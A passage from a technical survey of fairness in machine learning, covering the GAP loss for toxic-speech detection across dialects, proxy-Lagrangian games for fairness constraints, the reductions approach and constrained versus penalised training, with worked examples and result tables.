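| Fixed weights | 0.131 / 34.1 / 175.5 | 0.130 / 25.3 / 126.8 |
| PCGrad | 0.216 / 63.7 / 306.6 | 0.130 / 24.8 / 136.0 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.172 / 76.7 / 298.4 | 0.129 / 25.8 / 126.4 |

With the linear model, fixed weights were better on all three objectives. With the network, the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. The fixed weights in the table were all 1, so the weighted sum competed without elaborate tuning. Wang and Chen also cite two studies from 2022 in which simple weighted sums with standard regularisation matched or beat more complex rules.

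On synthetic data with a large imbalance between groups, the three methods had almost the same regret. The difference in prediction error between groups was 0.142 with fixed weights, 0.144 with PCGrad and 0.302 with Nash-MTL.

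## Toxic speech detection across dialects

In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to be equally accurate on tweets in different dialects. They computed the Pareto front between overall accuracy and the accuracy parity gap, which is the difference in accuracy between dialect groups. Their loss nearly closed the gap, although it compares the groups' average losses rather than their accuracies. Equalizing accuracy can also increase the number of tweets flagged in the disadvantaged dialect, as happened with the fairer model in an earlier version of the work.

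### Labels and inferred dialects

The main dataset contains 24,783 tweets, which annotators marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. Gupta and colleagues merge the first two categories into "toxic" and call the rest "safe". As in the COMPAS data, a positive decision harms the person it concerns, here by flagging their tweet as toxic.

The sensitive attribute is the tweet author's race, with dialect as a proxy. A model by Blodgett and others classifies each tweet as African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE).

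| Dialect | Toxic | Safe | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 8,725 | 302 | 97% |
| SAE | 11,895 | 3,861 | 75% |

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that dialect is only a weak indicator of race and that the dialect model makes mistakes. In a 2022 version of the work, a tweet counted as African American English only if the model gave it a probability of at least 80%, so tweets with fewer markers of the dialect went into the other group.

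Classifiers trained only for accuracy tend to treat AAE worse. In the 2022 version, three of them wrongly flagged 12% to 15% of the safe AAE tweets, compared with 5% to 8% of the safe SAE tweets. The labels may share this bias. Sap and others (2019) and Davidson and others (2019) found a strong association between markers of AAE and toxic labels. If an annotator wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive, a classifier that correctly lets it through is counted as wrong. Gupta and colleagues use the labels as they are and leave correcting them to future work.

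### Metric divergence

Gupta and colleagues argue that a training loss should correspond to the measure people will use to judge the system. They call a mismatch between the two "metric divergence", a term from earlier work, including research on search engines. In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) make the same argument for the related task of detecting which group a post targets.

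The term covers two problems. A loss may approximate the right measure badly, which produces the surrogate-fairness gap described in earlier sections. It may also approximate the wrong measure, a problem that better approximation cannot solve. For example, a developer may train a model to equalise false negative rates, and a regulator may then check its accuracy in each group.

Both papers compare their own loss with two that other researchers designed for different measures:

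- The class-wise loss, by Shen and others, aims at equal false negative rates. It splits the data by label and penalises the absolute difference between each group's average loss and the average for everyone with that label. The formula covers both labels, so it also penalises differences among safe posts.
- The adversarial loss, by Xia and others, aims at equal false positive rates. A second network tries to work out the group, and the classifier learns to make this difficult. Gupta and colleagues object that nobody has shown that a lower value of this loss means more equal false positive rates.

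They chose accuracy parity because it is a popular measure and they knew of no differentiable loss for it. They do not claim that it is better than other measures.

### From cross-entropy to a loss for accuracy parity

The derivation starts from the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a toxic post and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, where p is the classifier's predicted probability that the post is toxic. When p is the sigmoid of the classifier's score, this is the logistic loss.

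The next step deals with unequal numbers of toxic and safe posts. A classifier could do well on the AAE tweets by calling all of them toxic, so each post gets a weight inversely proportional to the frequency of its label. With the standard weights, which *Fairly Accurate* calculates separately for each group, the loss for group g becomes

L_g = ½ (average loss on toxic posts in g) + ½ (average loss on safe posts in g).

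The last step compares the groups. The Group Accuracy Parity loss, or GAP loss, is

(L_a − L_b)².

The squared difference between the two groups' losses is differentiable because each loss L is, and it penalizes an advantage for either group equally. The absolute difference would also do that, but it is not differentiable at zero.

The gradient of the GAP loss is 2(L_a − L_b) times the difference between the gradients of L_a and L_b. If group b has the higher loss, a step can reduce the difference by lowering L_b, raising L_a, or both. The formula is not weighted toward helping the worse-off group over harming the other. A classifier that gives every post a probability of ½ has a GAP loss of zero because its loss is the same for both groups.

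Training therefore combines the GAP loss with an accuracy loss. One version adds λ times the GAP loss to the cross-entropy. The other minimises

α × (weighted cross-entropy) + (1 − α) × (GAP loss),

with α between 0 and 1.

If the weights come from the counts within each group, the 302 safe AAE tweets account for half of the AAE group's total weight, and each one counts about 29 times as much as a toxic AAE tweet. A few mislabelled or misclassified tweets could therefore change L for the whole group.

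### Equal losses with unequal accuracy

Minimising the GAP loss does not necessarily minimise the difference in accuracy, although Gupta and colleagues state that the two have a one-to-one correspondence. Suppose, as a counterexample, that each of three groups has five toxic and five safe posts, so that the weights make no difference. The table gives the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A post is an error if this probability is below ½, and each group with errors has one among its toxic posts and one among its safe posts.

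| Group | Correct decisions | Errors | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 posts at 0.60 | none | 0.51 | 100% |
| b | 8 posts at 0.94 | 2 posts at 0.10 | 0.51 | 80% |
| c | 8 posts at 0.99 | 2 posts at 0.40 | 0.19 | 80% |

The GAP loss between groups a and b is practically zero, but the accuracy parity gap is 20 percentage points. The classifier is always right in group a, though with low confidence, and is sometimes badly wrong in group b despite being confident. Groups b and c have the same accuracy, but the GAP loss between them is 0.10, so training would keep changing a model that already satisfies accuracy parity.

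The example also contradicts a remark in *Fairly Accurate* that cross-entropy is the same for 1 error in 5 posts as for 3 errors in 15. That is true only if the probabilities have the same distribution in both samples. The paper is also wrong that the GAP loss always lies between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and group losses of 3 and 1 give a GAP loss of 4.

Equal losses keep the gap in error rates small when the losses themselves are small. In the balanced groups above, a group's error rate is at most its average loss divided by log 2. If both groups have a loss of 0.10, both error rates lie between 0 and 0.14, so the gap can't exceed 14 percentage points. At a loss of 0.51, the limit is 74 points. The GAP loss is thus another surrogate, and how well it works depends on whether the classifier is about equally confident in both groups.

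The label weights add a further mismatch, because the weighted loss corresponds to balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and safe posts. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of toxic tweets and 80% of safe ones in both dialects. Its balanced accuracy is 85% for each dialect, but its ordinary accuracy is about two points higher for AAE, because AAE tweets are more often labelled toxic. *Fairly Accurate* uses balanced accuracy to evaluate the models for this reason, whereas the 2025 article trains with the weighted loss and reports ordinary accuracy.

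### A network that produces classifiers

Gupta and colleagues compute the front with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The multi-gradient method in the previous section produced a list of separate models. A hypernetwork instead learns to turn a chosen trade-off α into a classifier, so a user can pick a point on the front and get the model without retraining.

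The simplest way to train a hypernetwork is to draw a random α at each step and have the hypernetwork produce classifier weights for it. The classifier then processes a batch with those weights, and gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork to lower the combined objective for that α. Over many steps, the hypernetwork learns how the best weights change with α. In these experiments, it produces weights only for the classification layer, which sits on top of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that turns each tweet into 768 numbers and stays fixed throughout.

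The hypernetwork that Gupta and colleagues chose, SUHNPF, also checks whether candidate solutions are optimal. It uses the Fritz John conditions, which for two objectives without constraints amount to Pareto stationarity, meaning that some weighted average of the two gradients must be zero. The solver accepts a small error, 0.001 in the 2022 version.

The 2022 version presents this check as an advantage for neural networks, arguing that a rival hypernetwork relies on conditions that hold only for convex functions. But in a nonconvex problem, a stationary model can still be dominated. The GAP loss is generally nonconvex even with a linear classification layer, because it squares the difference between two convex functions. Choosing models by a weighted sum, with α setting the weights, can then also miss parts of the Pareto front.

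The hypernetwork's main advantage is that it saves time. One training run of BERT took about 100 minutes, so five values of α would take about 500. With the hypernetwork, training took 160 minutes and extracting each classifier took 20, for a total of 260. The two approaches take equally long for two models, and each further model takes 20 minutes instead of 100. Since the lower layers never change, storing BERT's 768 numbers for each tweet and training only the small top layer for each α would be simpler and might save more time.

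A Pareto front also goes out of date as the content changes. Co-author De-Arteaga told Gallaga in *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI* that algorithms for detecting toxic speech may need continual updating and that designers may have to adapt them to the content they moderate.

### Results on tweets and comments

The second dataset comes from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and groups them by who they are about rather than who wrote them. Gupta and colleagues compare 49,782 comments about women with 39,735 about men, counting comments about both in each group. Only about 14% of the comments are toxic.

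Three kinds of network were trained without a fairness loss: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of words or characters; a BiLSTM, which processes the text in both directions; and BERT. All three were more accurate on SAE tweets than on AAE tweets, and on comments about women than on comments about men. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, then the accuracy parity gap in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

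| Network and fairness loss | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, none | 87.52 / 6.24 | 83.90 / 4.84 |
| BiLSTM, none | 87.60 / 6.91 | 83.94 / 4.46 |
| BERT, none | 88.84 / 5.88 | 84.68 / 3.88 |
| BERT, GAP loss | 87.32 / 0.09 | 84.38 / 0.28 |
| BERT, class-wise loss | 87.57 / 0.95 | 84.43 / 1.82 |
| BERT, adversarial loss | 86.27 / 2.36 | 83.61 / 1.26 |

The GAP loss left the smallest gap on both datasets, despite the weak theoretical correspondence. About half of the reduction in the gap on tweets came from lower accuracy for SAE, which fell from 90.35% to 87.35%, while accuracy for AAE rose from 84.47% to 87.26%.

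The 2025 article compares the fairness losses only for BERT. The 2022 version, which used an earlier loss for the same purpose, gives some evidence for the other networks. For BERT, the gap between dialects fell from 6.14 to 0.09 points, while overall accuracy fell from 92.03% to 91.50%. The gap also fell below half a point for the CNN and the BiLSTM, but their overall accuracy dropped by more than two points.

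The GAP loss unsurprisingly did best on accuracy parity, since the other two losses target different measures. The comparison supports the argument for choosing a loss that targets the right measure. It provides less evidence on whether the GAP loss approximates accuracy parity better than another surrogate for the same measure would, such as a steep sigmoid of the margin, because Gupta and colleagues did not test one.

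This table compares the losses along the front, using the hypernetwork results for BERT on the tweets. It lists the gap first and overall accuracy second.

| α | GAP loss | Class-wise loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.2 / 88.5 | 5.0 / 88.6 | 4.7 / 88.2 |
| 0.50 | 2.7 / 88.1 | 3.7 / 88.3 | 3.2 / 87.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 / 87.7 | 2.4 / 87.9 | 2.7 / 86.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 / 87.3 | 0.9 / 87.6 | 2.4 / 86.3 |

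Gupta and colleagues conclude that the GAP loss gives the best trade-off at every α. But the three losses have different scales, so the same α emphasizes fairness to different degrees. The GAP and class-wise models lie close to a single curve. For instance, the class-wise model at α = 0 has a slightly smaller gap and slightly lower accuracy than the GAP model at α = 0.25, so neither dominates the other. On tweets, the GAP loss mainly extends the front to smaller gaps. Its advantage is clearer on the comments, where the GAP model at α = 0.25 has a gap of 1.5 and an accuracy of 84.5%, and dominates the fairest class-wise model.

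The objective at α = 0 contains no accuracy term, yet the resulting models remain accurate. A likely reason is that training in the 2022 version began from the weights of the most accurate classifier. It may have stopped at the nearest model with equal losses.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these classifiers' quality. Labeling every comment safe would be right about 86% of the time, more often than any of the models, and would have a gap of only 1.3 points. The weighted cross-entropy gives up some accuracy to find toxic posts, so the accuracy objective also diverges from the metric it is meant to improve. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic posts found. With the GAP loss, it fell more noticeably than accuracy did, from 0.71 to 0.66 on tweets and from 0.65 to 0.58 on comments.

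### Who gets flagged

The 2025 article does not report false positive rates. The 2022 version does, although its loss did not target them. The table shows, in percent, how the results for BERT change from the most accurate model to the fairest one. The false positive rates come from test data. The last row can be calculated from the other two and the label counts.

| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.13 → 91.45 | 94.27 → 91.54 |
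| Safe tweets wrongly flagged | 13.27 → 8.79 | 4.63 → 7.26 |
| All tweets flagged | 86 → 89 | 72 → 71 |

The difference in false positive rates between AAE and SAE tweets fell from 8.6 points to 1.5. But the test set held a fifth of the data, so it had only about 60 safe AAE tweets, and wrong flags among them fell from roughly eight to five. Among the 770 or so safe SAE tweets, wrong flags rose from about 36 to 56. The difference narrowed partly because of these extra mistakes on SAE tweets, and the total number of wrong flags went up.

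False positives also explain very little of the gap in accuracy. Before the fairness training, about 96% of the model's errors on AAE were tweets labelled toxic that it failed to flag. Only 3.3% of AAE tweets are labelled safe, so the drop in false positives raised AAE accuracy by about 0.15 points. The rest of the 3.3-point gain came from flagging more of the tweets that annotators had labelled toxic.

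Accuracy parity is therefore a questionable way to address the complaint that classifiers flag AAE too readily. If the labels are right, the original model moderated AAE too leniently, and the fairer model corrects this. If annotators mistook dialect for abuse, some of the original model's apparent errors were correct decisions, and training for equal accuracy removes them. A loss based on false positive rates would target wrong flags directly, but the dataset has only 302 safe AAE tweets, which is little data to train on.

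### Detecting which group a post targets

Treating both kinds of error alike is easier to defend when neither prediction is clearly a benefit or a burden. In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta and colleagues make this case for a classifier that identifies which of seven racial and ethnic groups a post is about. They argue that mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse.

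The data contains 44,816 posts that target at least one of the groups, and some target several. The classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each group. The seven groups form 21 pairs, and the fairness term adds up the squared difference between the two groups' losses in each pair. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, supplies fixed features, and training adjusts the layers above it.

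The table gives the average balanced accuracy over the seven groups, the difference between the best and worst group, and macro-averaged precision and recall. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of posts about a group that the classifier finds.

| Loss | Average balanced accuracy | Largest difference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 77.3 | 21.9 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
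| Class-wise | 80.5 | 11.4 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| GAP | 82.0 | 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Balanced accuracy improved most for the two groups with the fewest posts. It rose from 65.0% to 79.0% for posts about Native Americans and from 67.9% to 78.3% for posts about Pacific Islanders. It fell by three points for posts about Black people, the group with the most posts, and by about one and a half points for posts about Middle Eastern people.

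The GAP model beat this baseline on both fairness and average performance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that group information helped training find a better solution. The baseline may also have been weak. A model trained on cross-entropy alone should be hard to beat on overall performance, and this one stopped after 21 passes through the data, compared with 27 for the GAP model.

The adversarial loss works only with two groups, so Gupta and colleagues compared it with the other losses on pairs of groups. For posts about Latinx and Middle Eastern people, the difference in balanced accuracy was 7.3 points without a fairness loss, 6.8 with the adversarial loss, 2.8 with the class-wise loss and 0.6 with the GAP loss. The GAP loss also produced the smallest difference for the two other pairs they describe, Asian and Black (1.2 points) and White and Latinx (2.1).

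The paper treats the low precision of the class-wise loss as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It argues that training focused on missed posts and neglected false alarms. This criticism assumes that the two errors are equally serious. If a moderation team uses the classifier to find attacks on a group, a missed post leaves the group unprotected, while a false alarm may only take up a moderator's time. If the team can handle the extra false alarms, it could reasonably prefer the class-wise loss, which found 71% of the relevant posts, compared with 68% for the GAP loss.

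## Games that check the true measure during training

Training with a fairness surrogate can produce unfair decisions because the algorithm never measures the decisions themselves. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) proposed using the surrogate only for its gradient. One part of the algorithm adjusts the model with that gradient, while the other adjusts the penalty weight by counting the model's actual decisions. The penalty therefore keeps growing while the decisions remain unfair, even if the surrogate satisfies the fairness constraint.

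### The two updates

Suppose a bank wants the approval rate in group a to exceed the rate in group b by at most ε. As before, D is the true difference between the two rates. The standard way to enforce such a limit uses the Lagrangian,

accuracy loss + λ(D − ε).

In game theory, the two parts of the algorithm are called players. The model player changes the parameters θ to lower this expression, and the weight player changes λ, which cannot be negative, to raise it. While D is above ε, λ grows, which gives the unfairness more weight.

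The model player needs the slope of D with respect to θ, which is zero almost everywhere. The weight player needs only the slope with respect to λ. That slope is D − ε, which one can get by counting decisions. Cotter and colleagues therefore replace D with a surrogate D_φ for the model player alone. In the simplest version of the method, each round makes two updates with step sizes η_λ and η_θ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (D − ε))

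θ ← θ − η_θ × gradient of (accuracy loss + λ D_φ)

Among the eight applicants from earlier sections, group a has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and group b has −1, −1, −1 and 3, so the true difference is 0.50 but the linear surrogate is zero. With a limit of 0.05, a step size of 0.1 and λ starting at zero, the first update raises λ by 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.045. If the weight player had used the surrogate, λ would have stayed at zero and the unfair model would have passed.

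The model player now lowers the surrogate below zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it can change each score separately, that η_θ is 1 and that there is no accuracy loss. Each score in group a then falls by about 0.011 and each score in group b rises by the same amount. No decision changes, so λ rises by another 0.045 and the scores move twice as far in the next round. In the thirteenth round, the surrogate reaches about −2.05 and six decisions change at once. The bank now refuses everyone in group a and approves everyone in group b.

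From then on, λ falls by 0.105 each round because D is −1. If the objective includes an accuracy loss, the scores could drift back as the penalty weakens, and the cycle could repeat. A bank that also wants to limit group b's advantage needs a second constraint with its own weight.

SearchFair also checks the true gap, but it trains a complete model for every weight it tries. The game changes the weights during a single run, which makes it practical to enforce many constraints at once.

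### Why the game is not zero-sum

With the ordinary Lagrangian, both players use the same expression, so one gains exactly what the other loses. This is no longer true when only one player uses the surrogate. In the first twelve rounds above, the model player's steps lowered its own objective but did not affect the weight player's, because no decision changed.

This matters for what training can achieve. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Finding one in a game that is not zero-sum is PPAD-complete, which means that an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Cotter and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker condition on the whole sequence of models and weights from a training run:

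- The model player could not have gained much by using one fixed model throughout.
- The weight player could not have gained much from any swapping rule, such as moving weight to the fairness constraint whenever it had been on accuracy.

In a longer article, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) call this a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium. Reaching it requires a more complicated weight update. The accuracy loss gets its own weight, all the weights add up to 1, and the algorithm updates them by multiplication instead of addition. With one constraint, both weights start at 0.5. In the example above, the first round would raise the fairness weight to 0.506 and lower the accuracy weight to 0.494.

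The resulting guarantee limits the true gap. The expected violation is at most what the weight player could still gain by swapping, divided by the average weight on accuracy. That gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

The accuracy guarantee is weaker because it compares the result only with models that satisfy the surrogate constraint. The theory also requires a surrogate that is never below the true difference, which rules out the linear surrogate. Cotter and colleagues use hinge functions, as in Wu and colleagues' upper bound. A model can keep this surrogate below 0.05 only if the mean score is at least 0.95 higher in group b than in group a. The theorem does not guarantee a result better than the best such model, though the method may find a much better one.

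For neural networks, the proof also assumes a subroutine that always finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights. In practice, stochastic gradient descent replaces this subroutine, and it is not guaranteed to find such a model.

### Why the guarantee is for a mixture

The game may never settle on a single model. The bank in the section on fronts had an accurate model with an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.20, a fair model with an error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.02, and a middle model that no λ selects. Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.10, which is exactly the middle model's gap. When λ is below about 0.39, the model player chooses the accurate model, whose gap is over the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above about 0.39, the player chooses the fair model, whose gap is under the limit, so λ falls.

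A mixture solves this problem. If the bank uses the accurate model for a random 4/9 of applicants and the fair model for the rest, the expected gap is 0.10 and the expected error is 0.189. The theorem covers a mixture of this kind, which draws each model from the run with probability proportional to the weight on accuracy at that point. Models from periods when the constraints were badly violated are therefore drawn less often.

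A training run can produce thousands of models, too many to deploy. To shrink the mixture, Cotter and colleagues measure the error and the true gaps of each stored model, then solve a linear programme for the probabilities that give the lowest expected error within the limits. With m constraints, the solution needs at most m + 1 models. The bank has one constraint and uses two models.

### Results

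Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data with linear models. They required the rate of positive decisions among high earners in each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the rate among all high earners. Each constrained result below is a mixture of three models. The last two columns give each group's rate on test data as a percentage of the rate among all high earners.

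| Method | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for the model player only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The hinge surrogate was so strict that using it for both players overshot the target and increased the error. Checking the true rates brought both groups almost to 95% without reducing accuracy. The mixture met every constraint in training and fell slightly short only on the test data.

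The longer article covers seven datasets, including four from Google. For four of the seven, the table shows the error rate and then the largest constraint violation, both measured on test data. A negative violation means that the model met every limit by some margin. The constrained columns use the best single model from each run, and the last one uses the simple additive update.

| Dataset | No constraint | Surrogate for both | Surrogate for model player only |
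|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.094 / 0.015 | 0.096 / −0.005 | 0.095 / −0.006 |
| Adult | 0.143 / 0.056 | 0.145 / −0.032 | 0.143 / −0.002 |
| COMPAS | 0.311 / 0.108 | 0.322 / 0.080 | 0.310 / −0.009 |
| Matching business records | 0.152 / 0.236 | 0.279 / 0.003 | 0.205 / 0.075 |

The bank task required demographic parity across five age bands, and Adult and COMPAS required versions of equal opportunity by race and sex. On COMPAS, checking the true measure produced a fairer and more accurate model than using the surrogate for both players did. The business task required the model to find at least 95% of true matches in each of 16 countries, among other limits. On that task, the strict surrogate came closer to meeting the limits on new data but had much higher error.

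Cotter and colleagues call the evidence for better solutions inconclusive in their discussion, but they advise practitioners that checking the true measure generally helps. The training results favour this advice, since the additive method's mixture had a lower training error than the hinge version's in six of the seven experiments and never had larger violations.

The more complicated weight update was clearly better in only one experiment, on deciding whether a search query called for a map. Using the last model of a run was riskier. On COMPAS, the error and the constraint violations swung up and down during training. When both players used the surrogate, the last model violated the training constraints more than an unconstrained model did.

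### Reweighted classification problems

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) also treats fair training as a game between a model and a set of penalty weights. The game is zero-sum because both players use the true measure. In each round, the method turns the current objective into an ordinary classification problem that weights some mistakes more heavily than others, and passes it to an existing learning algorithm.

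The conversion is simple for demographic parity. Suppose the groups are equally large and λ is 0.1. Multiplying the error plus λD by the number of applicants then gives the number of wrong decisions, plus 0.2 for each approval in group a, minus 0.2 for each approval in group b.

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Training label and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay | 0.2 | 1 | Approve, 0.8 |
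| Group a, would default | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse, 1.2 |
| Group b, would repay | −0.2 | 1 | Approve, 1.2 |
| Group b, would default | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse, 0.8 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so each applicant needs just one label and one weight. The weights are the same as in Bendekgey and Sudderth's log-sigmoid difference. When λ is above 0.5, some labels flip. At λ = 0.6, approving a sound borrower in group a costs 1.2 and refusing costs 1, so that person's training label becomes refusal, with a weight of 0.2.

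The constraint is exact because an approval counts the same whether the score is 0.1 or 100. But the total cost also counts yes-or-no decisions, so the learning algorithm usually minimises a weighted logistic loss or another accuracy surrogate instead. A linear model trained this way may not reach the lowest total cost possible for a linear model. The theory assumes a solver that does reach it, and Cotter and colleagues object that this assumption sidesteps the practical difficulty their own method addresses.

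The reductions approach is easier to combine with existing software. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of summaries of methods for reducing bias, notes that the version in the Fairlearn toolkit only needs a learner that can fit data and make predictions. The learner doesn't need access to the sensitive attribute or the fairness constraint. It could be a decision tree, which the gradient updates in the proxy-Lagrangian method could not train. But every round trains a new model, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

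### Objections to randomised decisions

Both methods produce mixtures, which Cotter and colleagues acknowledge are unappealing in practice. Mixtures take more memory and are harder to test and debug, and people may feel that a random decision is less fair even if it improves the fairness measure. An applicant could also apply repeatedly until a more favourable model comes up, though the bank could prevent this by tying the random draw to the applicant's identity.

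Shrinking the mixture helps with memory and testing but doesn't answer the objection to randomness. Randomness is often unnecessary, though, and that is the stronger reply. In the seven experiments, the best single model from the more complicated version was never worse than its mixture on both test error and test violation. Agarwal and colleagues also tried choosing one model from a grid of penalty weights. According to Cotter and colleagues, that model was generally as good as the mixture on test data. But a grid becomes impractical with many constraints because the number of weight combinations grows quickly.

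Another option, which Cotter and colleagues suggest as a heuristic, is to have the models in a mixture vote or to average them. This can undo the mixture's fairness. It can also lose the accuracy that mixing was meant to preserve, as in the bank example, where a weighted vote would always follow the fair model because it has 5/9 of the weight. None of these deterministic alternatives has the theoretical guarantee, so the bank has to check the chosen model's error and gap on new data.

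### Gaps that reopen on new data

Even if training uses the true measure, a model can satisfy a constraint exactly in training and violate it on new data, partly because of sampling error. In the longer article's Adult experiment, the constraint for Black people depended on only 345 high earners in the training data and 179 in the test data. If a model gives a positive decision to 60% of such people, the rate measured on 179 of them has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. The mixture from the guaranteed version had a violation of 0.018 in training but 0.056 on the test data, about the same as with no constraint.

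Overfitting adds to the problem. Training searches for a model whose fairness gap is small on one sample, and a flexible model can achieve this by changing decisions about a few people in ways that don't carry over to anyone else.

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving the players separate data. The model player trains on one half, and the weight player measures the gaps on the other half. If the model closes the gap only on its own half, the weight player still measures a violation and raises λ.

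The weight player could also overfit its half, but only to a limited extent, because it controls just one number per constraint. For n people in that half and m constraints, the likely difference between the measured and true violation scales roughly as √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Unlike the usual bound for training on a single dataset, this bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity. As with the original game, the proofs need strong assumptions, and the experiments used simpler algorithms that don't satisfy them.

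The table shows test error followed by the largest violation, averaged over 100 random splits. The one-dataset method used all the training data for both players. The networks for Adult and COMPAS were larger than necessary, to make overfitting more likely.

| Dataset | No constraint | One dataset | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 0.142 / 0.300 | 0.173 / 0.022 | 0.199 / −0.008 |
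| Matching business records | 0.156 / 0.278 | 0.222 / 0.073 | 0.221 / 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156 / 0.075 | 0.156 / 0.011 | 0.169 / 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 / 0.046 | 0.353 / 0.038 | 0.378 / 0.004 |

Using separate data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets but raised the error by between one and three percentage points, because the model learned from half as many people. It made no difference on the business data, where some countries had few examples. On Adult, the violation was already only 0.011 without separate data, so the extra error of 0.013 seems hard to justify unless the limit is strict.

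A simpler precaution is to train on all the data with a tighter limit than the one the model must meet later. Cotter and colleagues recommend this margin, but the comparison above doesn't include it, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires splitting the data.

### Constraints or plain penalties

A plain penalty keeps λ fixed for the whole run. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints because a limit keeps its meaning when others are added, while penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways. However, if a limit is set as a ratio, training can loosen it by making more mistakes on everyone. For example, if each group's false positive rate may be up to 125% of the overall rate, raising the overall rate from 4% to 8% raises the permitted rate from 5% to 10%. In their experience, a limit on the difference between the rates is more likely to give reasonable results.

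Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared constrained training with penalties on the newer census data. Their first task was to predict incomes above $50,000 in Oklahoma, with 14,333 people in the training set and a network with two hidden layers. The constrained methods limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. They included:

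- The augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on violations to the ordinary Lagrangian. A smoothed version also discourages large jumps in the parameters.
- The switching subgradient method, which takes a step to reduce the violation when it is too large and a step to reduce the loss otherwise.

The table gives test results averaged over ten runs. The approval measure is the average distance between each group's rate of positive decisions and the mean of the groups' rates. The equalised odds measure is the same quantity calculated separately for people with positive and negative labels, then averaged over the two.

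| Method | Error | Approval measure | Equalised odds measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Plain penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.168 |

The Lagrangian methods were fairer than the penalty but less accurate. The switching method kept the difference in losses closest to the limit during training, but its decisions were no fairer than those of the model with no fairness term, which is another example of the surrogate-fairness gap. All the constrained methods in the benchmark limited a difference in losses, and none gave the weight player the true decision rates, so the results don't show how well the proxy-Lagrangian game would have done.

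The second task used data from Virginia and five categories of marital status. Here the penalty applied to the same differences in loss as the constraints, which made the comparison fairer. Kliachkin and colleagues found that the two approaches performed about equally well, although the penalised model eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data.

The methods differed mainly in tuning. The penalty needed preliminary runs to find a good λ, and the results were sensitive to that choice. The constrained methods, especially the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, were less sensitive to their settings, but they still require choosing some, including the step size for the weights. Kliachkin and colleagues also note that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for the general problem they studied. For a single constraint and a small model, trying several penalty weights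 and counting the decisions each time may be just as practical.

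## When minimising a surrogate gives the right decisions

Song and colleagues prove that training with the linear fairness surrogate can produce exactly the right decisions, although it can also leave a classifier unfair. Their main example is the logistic loss plus a fixed weight λ times the covariance between group membership and the score. Minimising this objective gives the decisions with the lowest possible weighted sum of error and disparity if data is unlimited, the score can be any function of the features, and λ is below a certain limit. The theorem does not give the size of the disparity that remains.

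### The best rule under a fairness penalty

Suppose a bank knows two probabilities for every applicant: η, the chance that someone with these features would repay, and g, the chance that someone with these features belongs to group a. Let p be group a's share of all applicants, and let D be the approval rate in group a minus the rate in group b. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out which decisions minimise a weighted sum of error and disparity. In the units that Song and colleagues use, the sum is

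½ × error + λp(1 − p) × D.

With equally large groups, this is half the error rate plus λ/4 times D. Approving an applicant instead of refusing them changes the first term by ½ − η on average and the second by λ(g − p). The bank should therefore approve when

η − λ(g − p) > ½.

The left side is the applicant's adjusted value. The rule raises the threshold for people who are more likely than average to belong to group a and lowers it for everyone else. An attribute-aware bank knows whether g is 1 or 0, so it needs only one threshold per group.

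For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies η instead of being subtracted from it, and g and p become the corresponding probabilities among people with a positive label.

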